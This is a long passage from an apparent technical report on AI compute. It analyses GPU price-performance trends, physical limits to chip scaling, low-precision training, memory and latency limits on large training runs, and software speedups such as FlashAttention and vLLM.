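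The speed of the best chips grew faster than that of the whole range, but their speed per dollar grew slightly more slowly because their prices rose more steeply. Speed per watt grew faster than speed per dollar in both groups. If that also holds in real use and electricity prices don't change much, the purchase price makes up a growing share of the cost of a computation.

Memory bandwidth improved partly because NVIDIA began in 2016 to use high-bandwidth memory, which has a much wider connection to the chip. This more than doubled the best bandwidth in one generation, from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. Arithmetic speed still grew much faster than bandwidth. The best chip of 2007 could do about 4.5 operations for every byte it read from memory, while the best of 2025 could do about 290, which leaves many programs waiting for data.

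The price figures are the weakest part of the study. NVIDIA rarely publishes official prices for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Only 68 of the 102 chips had a usable price, so the per-dollar rate for the whole range is based on those. The speeds are theoretical peaks, which assume a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly.

### What buyers paid for

A list of chips gives a rarely sold model the same weight as one that fills data centres. In a 2026 series, Epoch AI weighted 24 kinds of chip by how much buyers spent on them in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

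performance per dollar = combined performance of all chips sold ÷ total spent on them

To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. By this measure, 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second count the same as 500 trillion 16-bit ones, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers does not score higher.

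Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, doubling every 1.7 years on average. But it grew by only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, and then roughly doubled in a year.

The reason is that buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and its close relative, the H200, for a long time. The two accounted for 86% of spending at the end of 2023 and still 70% in the second quarter of 2024, while their estimated price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Buyers then switched to the Blackwell generation, and by the end of 2025 its GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of spending. These offered 1.8 and 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Because the three years include only one big change of generation, the 49% average is a poor guide to any single year.

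These figures reflect profit margins and trade rules as well as technology. The H20, which NVIDIA designed mainly for export under American trade restrictions, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times as much as the H100, but Epoch AI uses the price Google paid its manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include a large profit. An outside customer would probably have got less performance per dollar from Google than that.

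### Why published rates differ

The main estimates of growth in performance per dollar use different chips, prices and kinds of arithmetic.

| Estimate | Chips | Arithmetic | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older study | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | about 33% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | best NVIDIA chip of each year, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | about 37.5% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 NVIDIA chips, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 40.8% |
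| Epoch AI, 2026 series | 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | adjusted for bits | 49% |

Many forecasts have used a doubling time of about 2.5 years, which comes from the older Epoch AI study. That study is now mainly of historical interest, because its data stop in 2021 and its 32-bit measure leaves out most of the performance that matrix units added. In the study, the doubling time was 2.1 years for GPUs that researchers used for machine learning, but almost 3 years for the GPU with the best price-performance in each month. Epoch AI suspected that the machine-learning figure partly reflected laboratories buying better GPUs over time.

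Estimates of growth also depend on how the data are grouped. Epoch AI's later work on machine-learning hardware tracks ordinary arithmetic and matrix units as separate trends, so neither trend includes the jump from one to the other. This is one reason Epoch AI finds 16-bit speed growing by 36% a year while Del Sozzo and colleagues find 62%. Epoch AI's data also cover a much wider range of devices.

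Some estimates differ only in how they are presented. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a study by Martin Baily and others in which the price of a given computing speed falls by about 24% a year. At 76% of the original price, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.32, times as much speed. That 32% gain is almost the same as the 31% that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for 32-bit arithmetic.

The highest published rate of improvement comes from Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 he presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on the B200, with zeros skipped. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this is a gain of 138% a year, but they reject it as a guide to the future because number formats cannot keep getting shorter. The rate also measures speed per chip,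 so it does not account for the rise in chip prices.

In Epoch AI's comparison, the GB300 has roughly 200 times the P100's performance, adjusted for bits, but costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar has therefore risen less, by a factor of about 37. If utilisation and hardware lifetime stay the same, work that once used up $37,000 worth of P100s now uses up $1,000 worth of GB300s. The gain per dollar averages about 49% a year over the nine years between the two chips, the same as Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025.

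However, the figure of 200 depends on 4-bit arithmetic, even after adjusting for the number of bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, a chip of the same generation, at 14,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 4,500 trillion with 8-bit ones. Halving the number of bits more than triples the chip's speed, so the adjustment removes only part of the gain. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the B300 is only about 106 times faster than the P100. At 5.5 times the price, that is 19 times the performance per dollar, or growth of 39% a year, close to the long-run rate for NVIDIA's best chips.

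The cost equation counts operations regardless of how many bits each one uses, so the factor of 19 applies to training with 16-bit numbers. A trained network that runs just as well with 4-bit numbers gets about 660 times as many operations per second as the P100 offered, or 120 times as many per dollar.

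## How much GPU growth remains

Some sources of past GPU growth are nearly used up. By Dally's estimate, for example, matrix units have already cut the overhead of handling instructions to 22% of the energy of 16-bit arithmetic, so removing the rest would save less than a fifth of the total. There is more room to shrink transistors, reduce energy use and shorten the numbers used in calculations, but each has a limit.

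### Smaller transistors

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) estimates how fast an ordinary GPU could become as transistors shrink. The researchers used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They began with 21 features that might explain a chip's peak speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, such as clock speed and memory size, and found that transistor size and the number of cores were enough.

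They then extended the trends in both until each reached a limit. They assumed that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, which is a few atoms across. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one. The lowest number of transistors per core in the data was 600,000, and the lowest among GPUs used for machine learning was about 2.4 million. The researchers thought the limit was probably between these two figures.

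In 1,000 runs of the calculation with different trends and limits, the median date at which transistors stopped shrinking was 2030, and the median date at which the number of cores stopped growing was 2033. GPU speed levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The H100, released in 2022, reaches about 6.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the forecast limit is 1.5 to 15 times higher. If this speed keeps doubling every 2.3 years, chips will reach the top of that range in about 2031, so the forecast still looks reasonable for this kind of arithmetic. But neural networks do most of their arithmetic on matrix units, which the forecast model leaves out. The H100's matrix units already reach the top of the range with 16-bit numbers, and the B300 reaches 14 times that speed with 4-bit numbers.

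The model also leaves out chips with several layers of transistors, which could raise the limit. It accounts for heat only indirectly, through some of the estimates of minimum transistor size, and it assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their past pace until they hit the limit. Either simplification could make the forecast too optimistic.

Transistor density provides another estimate of how much growth remains. According to Epoch AI's summary, Veedrac, a pseudonymous online writer, argued in 2021 that the number of transistors per square millimetre could still increase 20- to 100-fold. The lower figure came from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast that projected about 1 billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, compared with about 50 million on NVIDIA's chips in 2021. The higher figure requires stacking transistors in layers without losing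 much space to wiring and power.

Chips have since achieved only part of that growth. Hardwareluxx's *Feynman mit GPU-Stacking, C-HBM4 und Rosa-CPU* (2026) lists 208 billion transistors for a Blackwell GPU and 336 billion for Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation. Each GPU has two dies. If Rubin's dies are as large as the H100's, at 814 square millimetres, they hold about 206 million transistors per square millimetre, which is four times the density of the chips Veedrac started from and about twice the H100's. Reaching 1 billion per square millimetre by 2028 would take a fivefold increase in two years, although the last doubling took about four.

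The later 2022 edition of the same roadmap projected less progress, with the spacing between transistor gates shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, density would rise by a factor of just 1.6. Any further increase in density would have to come from stacking.

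On-chip memory, which keeps data close to the arithmetic units, has been even harder to shrink. In 2022 TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's GPUs, reported that the memory cell in one of its 3-nanometre processes was no smaller than the one in its 5-nanometre process.

Shrinking transistors also no longer makes them cheaper. *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre process, and had risen back to about its 2005 level by the 3-nanometre process. Denser chips are still faster, but most future gains in performance per dollar will have to come from something other than smaller transistors.

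### Energy per operation

If a chip has more transistors in the same area, each one has to use less energy or the chip will overheat. Ho and colleagues estimated how little energy an operation could take on a chip made with CMOS, the standard type of transistor circuit. Their model has one part for switching transistors and another for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

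N is the number of transistors that switch during an operation, and Q is the energy each one loses. In the model, each switch also charges one wire. L is the length of that wire, C is its capacitance per metre (the charge each metre takes per volt), and V is the voltage. Idle transistors also lose energy by leaking current, but the researchers found that this loss was too small to matter.

For Q, they started from the physical minimum for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A reliable switch needs at least ten times as much, so they used a range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. For N, they started from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and typically only a tenth of them switch at a time, which gives a minimum of 30. They set the maximum at 3,000 to allow for control circuits and other overhead.

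In the middle of these ranges, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Repeating the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range gives an average limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction.

To compare the 4-bit limit with existing chips, Ho and colleagues divided it by 16, because a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers needs roughly 16 times as many parts as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². In a shorter account of the work, they estimate that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

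The B300 performs about 2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, based on the speed and power figures that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected. That leaves room for about a 140-fold improvement before the limit, but the B300 is only 45% better than the H100 after three years. The limit is also generous because it is based mainly on the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, while real chips use much of their energy fetching data over longer wires.

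Getting close to the limit would take lower voltages and better wires than the industry expects to have. The 2022 roadmap projects a voltage of 0.6 volts and no improvement in capacitance over 15 years. Using those values, the roadmap's gate spacing for 2037, and 300 switches per operation, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per joule, 11 times as many as the H100 and about 7 times as many as the B300.

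Cannell reached a similar figure in his essay on the brain's efficiency. He calculated that a 2021 GPU used about 100 times the minimum energy for each reliable switch. But each switch also has to charge wires, which he thought reduced the possible improvement to about tenfold.

The main disagreement is about how far wires can improve. Cannell calculated that sending a bit at 1 volt takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. The formula from Ho and colleagues gives twice that at the same voltage and today's capacitance, so they roughly agree about existing wires. Cannell thought that signalling at 0.1 volts, with complex error correction, could cut the energy to a tenth. The middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges is about 0.25 volts and a third of today's capacitance, which makes the energy about 50 times lower than their formula gives for existing wires. But they also found that capacitance per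 metre had hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Cannell's tenfold estimate is therefore probably a better guide to the next decade, even if physics allows a larger reduction.

He expected density to rise by up to 100 times but energy efficiency by less than ten times, so a denser chip would produce far more heat per square millimetre. Its owner would have to keep much of it switched off or cool it in some extreme way. Veedrac was less worried, because engineers have already run cooling liquid through channels inside a chip.

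Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip itself cost $30,000 in 2023. But even if H100s were free, the cost of an operation would fall only elevenfold, because the electricity would still have to be paid for. Ho and colleagues note that electricity is starting to cost about as much as manufacturing the chips. This suggests that much of the purchase price is the seller's markup, so stronger competition could bring a large one-time fall in prices without any technical progress.

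### Shorter numbers

Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed rather than quadrupling it, because only the multiplying circuits shrink to a quarter. The exact gain depends on the chip's design. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists the GB200 as twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. With 4-bit numbers, the GB200 is four times as fast as with 16-bit ones, and the GB300 is six times as fast. Neither chip is faster with 6-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones.

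Storing numbers in fewer bits causes more problems when training a network than when running a finished one, because training makes many small adjustments that rounding can erase. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

NVIDIA tested the format by training a language model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and comparing it with the same model trained with 8-bit numbers. Two techniques limited the rounding errors. One rounds the error signals up or down at random, with probabilities that make the rounding errors cancel out on average. The other mixes neighbouring numbers together before rounding, so that one very large value doesn't distort the scale its group shares.

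The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run, though the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse at programming, scoring 57.4% against 59.9% on one test, but NVIDIA suspected that the difference was partly noise.

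However, NVIDIA kept about 16% of the model's main layers in 16-bit numbers, along with the attention step, and stored the master copy of the weights in 32 bits. When the researchers used 4-bit numbers in every main layer, training broke down.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested whether better methods could remove this restriction. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and a sparse model with 30 billion, about 3 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens each. Their best method, which combined techniques from several earlier studies, ended with a loss less than 1.2% above that of 16-bit training for the first model and less than 0.81% above for the second. But these runs also kept the last 15% of the layers in 16-bit numbers. When the researchers used 4-bit numbers throughout the smaller model, training broke down after about 300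 billion tokens.

They also found that short tests were misleading, because methods that looked best early on often fell behind, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. The results may therefore not hold for the largest models, which train on more than ten times as much text as the models tested. Both studies also come largely from NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

Making up even a 1% difference in loss takes considerably more computation. According to a 2020 scaling law that Asterisk quotes, ten times more computation reduces the loss by only 11%. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.8 to 1.2% would take about 17 to 27% more computation.

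The layers that stay in 16-bit numbers reduce the benefit further. If they account for 15% of the arithmetic and the rest runs six times faster, as on a GB300, the whole calculation runs 3.4 times faster than in 16-bit. Using 8-bit numbers throughout would make it twice as fast, so moving from 8 bits to 4 makes it only 1.7 times faster. After allowing for the extra computation, the gain is about 1.4 times, well short of the threefold increase in peak speed.

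Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubled speed, those two would make calculations four times faster. Memory would improve by less because the scale factors also take up space. With 2-bit numbers and the same scale factors, each weight would take up 2.5 bits, or 56% of what it takes now. Training already fails when every layer uses 4 bits, so fewer bits may not speed it up any further with present methods. A trained network can tolerate more rounding, but a 2-bit number has only four possible values.

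### Memory and very large training runs

Asterisk reports that over 20 years, peak arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold while the bandwidth of ordinary memory chips rose only 30-fold. High-bandwidth memory narrows the gap by stacking chips in layers, but heat makes it hard to add more layers, because warm memory loses data faster and must be refreshed more often. It is also expensive, at $120 per gigabyte in 2023 compared with $3 for ordinary memory, according to Asterisk. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin GPU would cost about $35,000, more than a whole H100 cost at the time, so NVIDIA presumably pays much less.

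Memory had also become scarce by the end of 2025. Data centres were buying so much that in December Micron, one of the few companies that make high-bandwidth memory, announced it would stop selling memory to consumers to supply its larger customers. A shortage like this raises the price of GPUs without making them faster, which lowers their price-performance.

Asterisk concluded that slow memory might allow the computation in a training run to grow only threefold by 2030. That estimate was too pessimistic because it assumed that chips would have to wait for most of their data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) explains that a GPU can fetch data while it is still calculating. Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers. With large matrices, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so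 the GPU doesn't have to wait for the data.

Epoch AI finds that very large training runs face a different limit. Companies rarely train a model for more than six months, because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the end. A larger run therefore needs more GPUs, and each GPU gets a smaller piece of every matrix. As the pieces shrink, each GPU's arithmetic falls faster than the amount of data it has to move, and the GPUs have to exchange results more often. For a three-month run on 2024 hardware, Epoch AI estimates that GPU utilisation starts to fall sharply at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

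The largest training run known at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one four-hundredth of the limit of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training runs kept growing by four to five times a year, they would reach the limit in about four years. Faster chips don't necessarily raise it. The H100 reaches the limit at a smaller scale than the older A100, because its memory and network connections improved less than its arithmetic speed.

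An organisation could still go past this point by accepting lower utilisation and paying more. A harder limit comes from latency, the time a signal takes to travel between GPUs. Training proceeds in steps, and the weights have to change after each one before the next can begin. Epoch AI expresses the limit on the number of parameters as:

parameters ≤ (training time × batch size) ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

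The batch size is the number of tokens the network processes in each step. The 80 assumes that the network learns from 20 tokens per parameter and that its GPUs exchange results four times per layer in each step. With 120 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and a latency of 9 millionths of a second, the largest possible network has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP and 2 billion steps. That leaves about 4 thousandths of a second for each step, and the signals between GPUs alone would use up all of that time.

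Larger batches would raise both limits because they reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, adding tokens to a batch does little to improve each step. Epoch AI assumed cautious growth in batch size, but a study by Zhang and others, published a few days before Epoch AI's, suggested that batches could grow faster. With that faster growth, utilisation would not fall until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

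Training a network with 10¹⁴ parameters, the low estimate of the number of connections in the brain, could require more or less compute than the first limit, depending on the amount of text used. With as much text as Llama 3 was trained on, it would require the 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP calculated earlier, about half the first limit. With 20 tokens per parameter, it would require 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 60 times the first limit but still within the limit for larger batches.

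### NVIDIA's plans

In its March 2026 roadmap update, NVIDIA planned to release its Rubin chips in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*, 2026). Only Rubin has reached customers, with shipments beginning in August 2026.

Rubin Ultra will put four dies in one package, where Rubin has two, and will have 1 terabyte of memory, about three and a half times as much as Rubin. NVIDIA also plans a new rack, called Kyber, that holds 144 of these packages. According to Tom's Hardware, the rack should be at least four times as fast as a current rack of 72 Blackwell packages. But it would also have four times as many dies, 576 instead of 144, because each Blackwell package has two. A fourfold gain would therefore require no improvement in the dies themselves, and a higher price and greater electricity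 use could offset most of it.

NVIDIA plans to stack GPU dies in Feynman, a kind of change that Epoch AI's 2022 model left out. Hardwareluxx notes that NVIDIA has not explained how it will cool them.

The schedule may also slip. In July 2026 Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems, and NVIDIA said its roadmap was intact. But Huang did not address rumours that the Kyber racks had been delayed from 2027 to 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

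### Specialised and analogue chips

A chip designed for one job can leave out everything that job doesn't need. Asterisk estimates that specialised chips could be up to ten times faster than general ones with the same number of transistors. Its example is Google's third-generation TPU, which had two to four times the peak speed of NVIDIA's V100 despite an older manufacturing process. But NVIDIA has since devoted much more of its chips' area to matrix units, so GPUs already have some of that gain.

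NVIDIA's roadmap now includes specialised chips from Groq, a company that designs processors for running trained language models. According to Hardwareluxx, the current chip keeps its data in 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, which is faster to access than separate memory chips. But that is too little to store a large network efficiently. The compressed version of Mistral Large 4, at 610 gigabytes, would need more than 1,200 of these chips, compared with three Rubin GPUs. On-chip memory cells have almost stopped shrinking, so capacity per chip will grow slowly.

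Analogue chips would go further. They represent a number by an amount of charge or current and can multiply by a weight where it is stored, so they would not have to fetch it from memory. Cannell calculated that reading all the weights of a brain-sized network once from memory 3 centimetres away would take about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. GPUs use less energy per input because they use each weight for many inputs before fetching the next one.

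Precision is the difficulty, because random noise disturbs the charge. By Cannell's formula, each extra bit of precision requires four times as many charged particles, so a 4-bit value needs about 256 and an 8-bit value about 65,000. The prototypes he reviewed used around 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation at less than 8 bits. The B300 uses about eight times as much energy per operation with 4-bit numbers, although that figure includes memory and everything else in the package.

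Other proposals replace the transistor. One candidate is the memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through it. Researchers have made memristors as small as 1 nanometre. Optical switches can be far faster than transistors, but the channels that guide the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, so few fit on a chip. Asterisk puts the possible gain from all such technologies at 5 to 1,000 times, but adds that it "might not happen at all".

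### The room left in each source

The factors in the table overlap, so multiplying them together would count some gains twice. For example, denser chips can run at full speed only if each operation uses less energy, and shorter numbers are one way to reduce that energy. For a chip with a fixed power supply and number format, the sevenfold improvement in energy use is probably the tightest limit over the next decade.

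| Source of growth | Factor left | Basis | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit speed | 1.5 to 15, from the H100 | Epoch AI's 2022 model | Leaves out stacking and treats heat only indirectly |
| Less instruction overhead | about 1.2 | Dally's energy figures | Small in any case |
| Transistor density | 1.6 to 25, from Rubin | 2022 industry roadmap; Veedrac | Stacking, cooling and cost per transistor |
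| Energy per 16-bit operation | 7 by 2037, 140 at the limit, from the B300 | Ho and colleagues | Voltage and wires; the limit could be five times higher or lower |
| Shorter numbers in training | about 1.4, from 8 bits to 4 | NVIDIA; Agrusa and colleagues | Results for the largest models |
| Shorter numbers in finished networks | up to 4, from 4 bits to 1 | Two more halvings | Loss of accuracy |
| More dies per package | 2 by 2027 | NVIDIA's roadmap | Raises price and power as well as speed |
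| Specialised digital chips | up to 10 | Asterisk | GPUs already have some of this gain |
| Analogue, optical and other new switches | 5 to 1,000, or none | Asterisk | No proven large-scale product |
| Size of an efficient training run | 400, from the largest known in 2024 | Epoch AI | How far batch size can grow |

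## Software that runs the same network faster

Better software can run the same network faster by reducing the time a chip sits idle before data arrives, or by reaching the same result with less arithmetic. Cannell's B includes both kinds of speedup.

### Why a GPU waits

The roofline model, a standard way to estimate how fast a program can run, compares the time a chip needs for arithmetic with the time it needs to read data:

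attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

*Pipeline-Native Transformers*, a 2026 paper on running language models on ordinary processors, gives the example of a processor that can do 1 trillion FLOP/s and read 50 gigabytes per second. It has to do 20 operations on each byte it reads to reach its peak speed, so a program that does only 5 runs at a quarter of that speed. GPUs need many more operations per byte. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) calculate that the H100 NVL needs 214. This version of the H100 can do 835 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.9 terabytes per second.

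A language model that writes text for one user falls far short of this. For each token, the chip reads every weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the program does about one operation per byte.

Suppose the network has 10 billion parameters, which take up 20 gigabytes. The H100 NVL needs 5.1 milliseconds to read them but only 0.024 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so it can generate at most 195 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are busy 0.5% of the time.

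If 100 users share the chip, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Reading still takes 5.1 milliseconds, and the chip can do the arithmetic, which now takes 2.4 milliseconds, while it reads. Together the users get up to 19,500 tokens per second, 100 times as many as before, and nobody waits longer.

This explains why Cannell's B was only 0.05 for a single copy of a network. His example had 1 billion synapses, or 4 gigabytes of weights in the 32-bit format usual in 2015. NVIDIA's K40, a data-centre GPU from 2013, could read 288 gigabytes per second, enough to read all the weights 72 times a second, though Cannell estimated 50. When the GPU runs 100 copies at 10 updates per second, it reads the weights only 10 times a second, and arithmetic becomes the limit.

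Training and reading a prompt don't have this problem, because the network processes many tokens at once. Siavashi and colleagues measured how busy the H100's processors were during the main matrix multiplications of four language models, one of them sparse. Outside the sparse model's expert layers, the processors were 73 to 97% busy when the models processed new prompts and 6.5 to 12.7% busy when they generated text for one to eight users. Even the low figures overstate the useful work, because the chip's matrix units process blocks of 64 rows with one row per user, so eight users fill only an eighth of each block.

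### Faster convolutions, 2014 to 2016

When Cannell wrote his essay, the most visible software gains were in image recognition. The main operation in an image network is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, across the picture.

In 2014 NVIDIA released cuDNN, a library of fast routines for neural networks. It treats convolution as matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well. The simplest method is to copy every patch of the picture into one large matrix, but neighbouring patches overlap, so with 3 × 3 patches most numbers get copied nine times. cuDNN saves memory by building small pieces of the matrix on the chip as it needs them. Its developers reported that it made a standard network run 36% faster in Caffe, a popular program for training networks.

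Other routines reduced the amount of arithmetic. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, which turns the sliding operation into one multiplication per wave, so the number of multiplications doesn't depend on the size of the grid. At the end of 2014, researchers at Facebook reported that their FFT routines were up to 23.5 times faster than cuDNN on an artificial test case. The method works best with large grids, but designers were already moving to 3 × 3 grids.

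Andrew Lavin and Scott Gray found a better method for small grids in 2015, based on earlier work by the mathematician Shmuel Winograd. Sliding three weights (g₀, g₁, g₂) along four inputs (d₀ to d₃) gives two results:

y₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂

y₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂

This takes six multiplications. Winograd's method takes four:

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂) × g₀

m₂ = (d₁ + d₂) × (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

m₃ = (d₂ − d₁) × (g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

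m₄ = (d₁ − d₃) × g₂

The results are y₀ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and y₁ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄. The program can calculate the sums of weights once and reuse them across the whole picture. In two dimensions the saving applies in both directions, which cuts 36 multiplications to 16, a factor of 2.25. NVIDIA added the method to cuDNN in 2016.

Winograd's method raises the limit on B from 0.5 to about 1.1 for 3 × 3 layers, not counting the extra additions. Cannell's B of about 1 was therefore possible in principle for image networks, but only on a chip that was almost never idle. Cannell wrote in 2015 that GPU software had not reached its limits, and that he was working on a program at least ten times faster for the networks that interested him.

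### Attention without the extra reading and writing

Transformers don't benefit much from faster convolutions, because most of their work is matrix multiplication. But attention, the step that compares each token with the others, used to waste a lot of time reading and writing memory.

Attention produces a table of scores with a row and a column for every token. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries and takes 134 megabytes in 16-bit numbers. A large network produces dozens of these tables in each layer. An ordinary program writes each table to memory, reads it back to turn the scores into percentages, writes the percentages to memory, and reads them back to combine the tokens.

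FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, divides the table into tiles that fit in the chip's own fast memory, so the full table never leaves the chip. Each percentage still depends on a whole row, because the program calculates it by dividing the exponential of a score by the sum of the exponentials in that row. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running sum and a partial result for each row. It also tracks the highest score so far and subtracts it from every score to keep the exponentials small. When a later tile contains a higher score, the program scales down the earlier sum and result to match. The final answer is the same as before, apart from rounding. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used programming library.

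Version 2 divided the work on a single text among more of the chip's processors and reached up to 73% of the peak on an A100. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that version 2 reached only 35% on the newer H100. Version 3 loads data, multiplies matrices and calculates exponentials at the same time. It was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2 and reached 75% of the H100's peak.

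The next generation of chips required another rewrite. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that the matrix units in each of the B200's processors do 8,192 operations per clock tick, twice as many as on the H100, but the unit that calculates exponentials still does only 16. For a typical tile, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 ticks, so doing one after the other would take twice as long as doing both at once. Version 4 does both at once and calculates some of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units. It reached 71% of the chip's peak speed and ran up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN.

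The best utilisation was therefore 73% on the A100, 75% on the H100 and 71% on the B200. The later versions kept software from falling behind the hardware but didn't bring it much closer to the limit. Further gains on the B200 have been small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a program that was on average 7.3% faster than version 4 across 24 tests, but 1.5% slower in one of the four groups of tests.

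### Serving many users at once

Processing several users' requests together is called batching. It works less well in practice than in the example with 100 users, because each user also needs some memory. A transformer stores numbers for every earlier token in a user's text, in what engineers call the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The chip has to read this cache for every new token. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the minimum time for one user:

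time per token = (bytes of weights + bytes of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has about 16 gigabytes of weights. The dimensions that Siavashi and colleagues list imply that its cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token, or 1.07 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. On an H100 NVL, one user could get about 227 tokens per second. Fifty users would need 54 gigabytes of cache, so the chip would have to read 70 gigabytes, including the weights, for every round of tokens. Each user would get about 56 tokens per second, or 2,800 in total. Batching 50 users therefore increases the chip's total output only about 12 times in this case. With 100 users, the caches would not fit in the chip's 94 gigabytes of memory.

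Larger batches therefore eventually stop helping. *PAPI* (2025) found that when an A100 processed eight tokens per user at a time, the main layers of a 30-billion-parameter model reached the chip's arithmetic limit with batches of more than 32 users. Attention was still limited by memory speed at every batch size, because users can't share a cache unless their texts begin the same way. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) calculates that for the models it studied, even with an unlimited batch size, the number of operations per byte would be 5 to 22 times too low to keep the GPU busy.

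Better use of memory makes room for more users. Early serving programs set aside one continuous stretch of memory for the longest answer a user might get, and much of it stayed empty. vLLM, which Berkeley researchers released in 2023, divides the cache into small blocks, 16 tokens each by default, and assigns them as the text grows. Operating systems have used this idea, called paged memory, for decades. The researchers found that earlier programs filled only 20 to 38% of their cache memory with useful data, and that vLLM served two to four times as many requests.

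vLLM can also reuse the cache when two requests begin with the same text, as successive messages in a conversation do. When Siavashi and colleagues tested this with short inputs, the processors went from over 90% busy on average during the main matrix multiplications to between 8 and 11%. The chip looks less efficient by this measure because it has skipped most of the arithmetic, yet the answer costs less. Utilisation is useful for comparing programs that do the same work, but a program can also save money by doing less.

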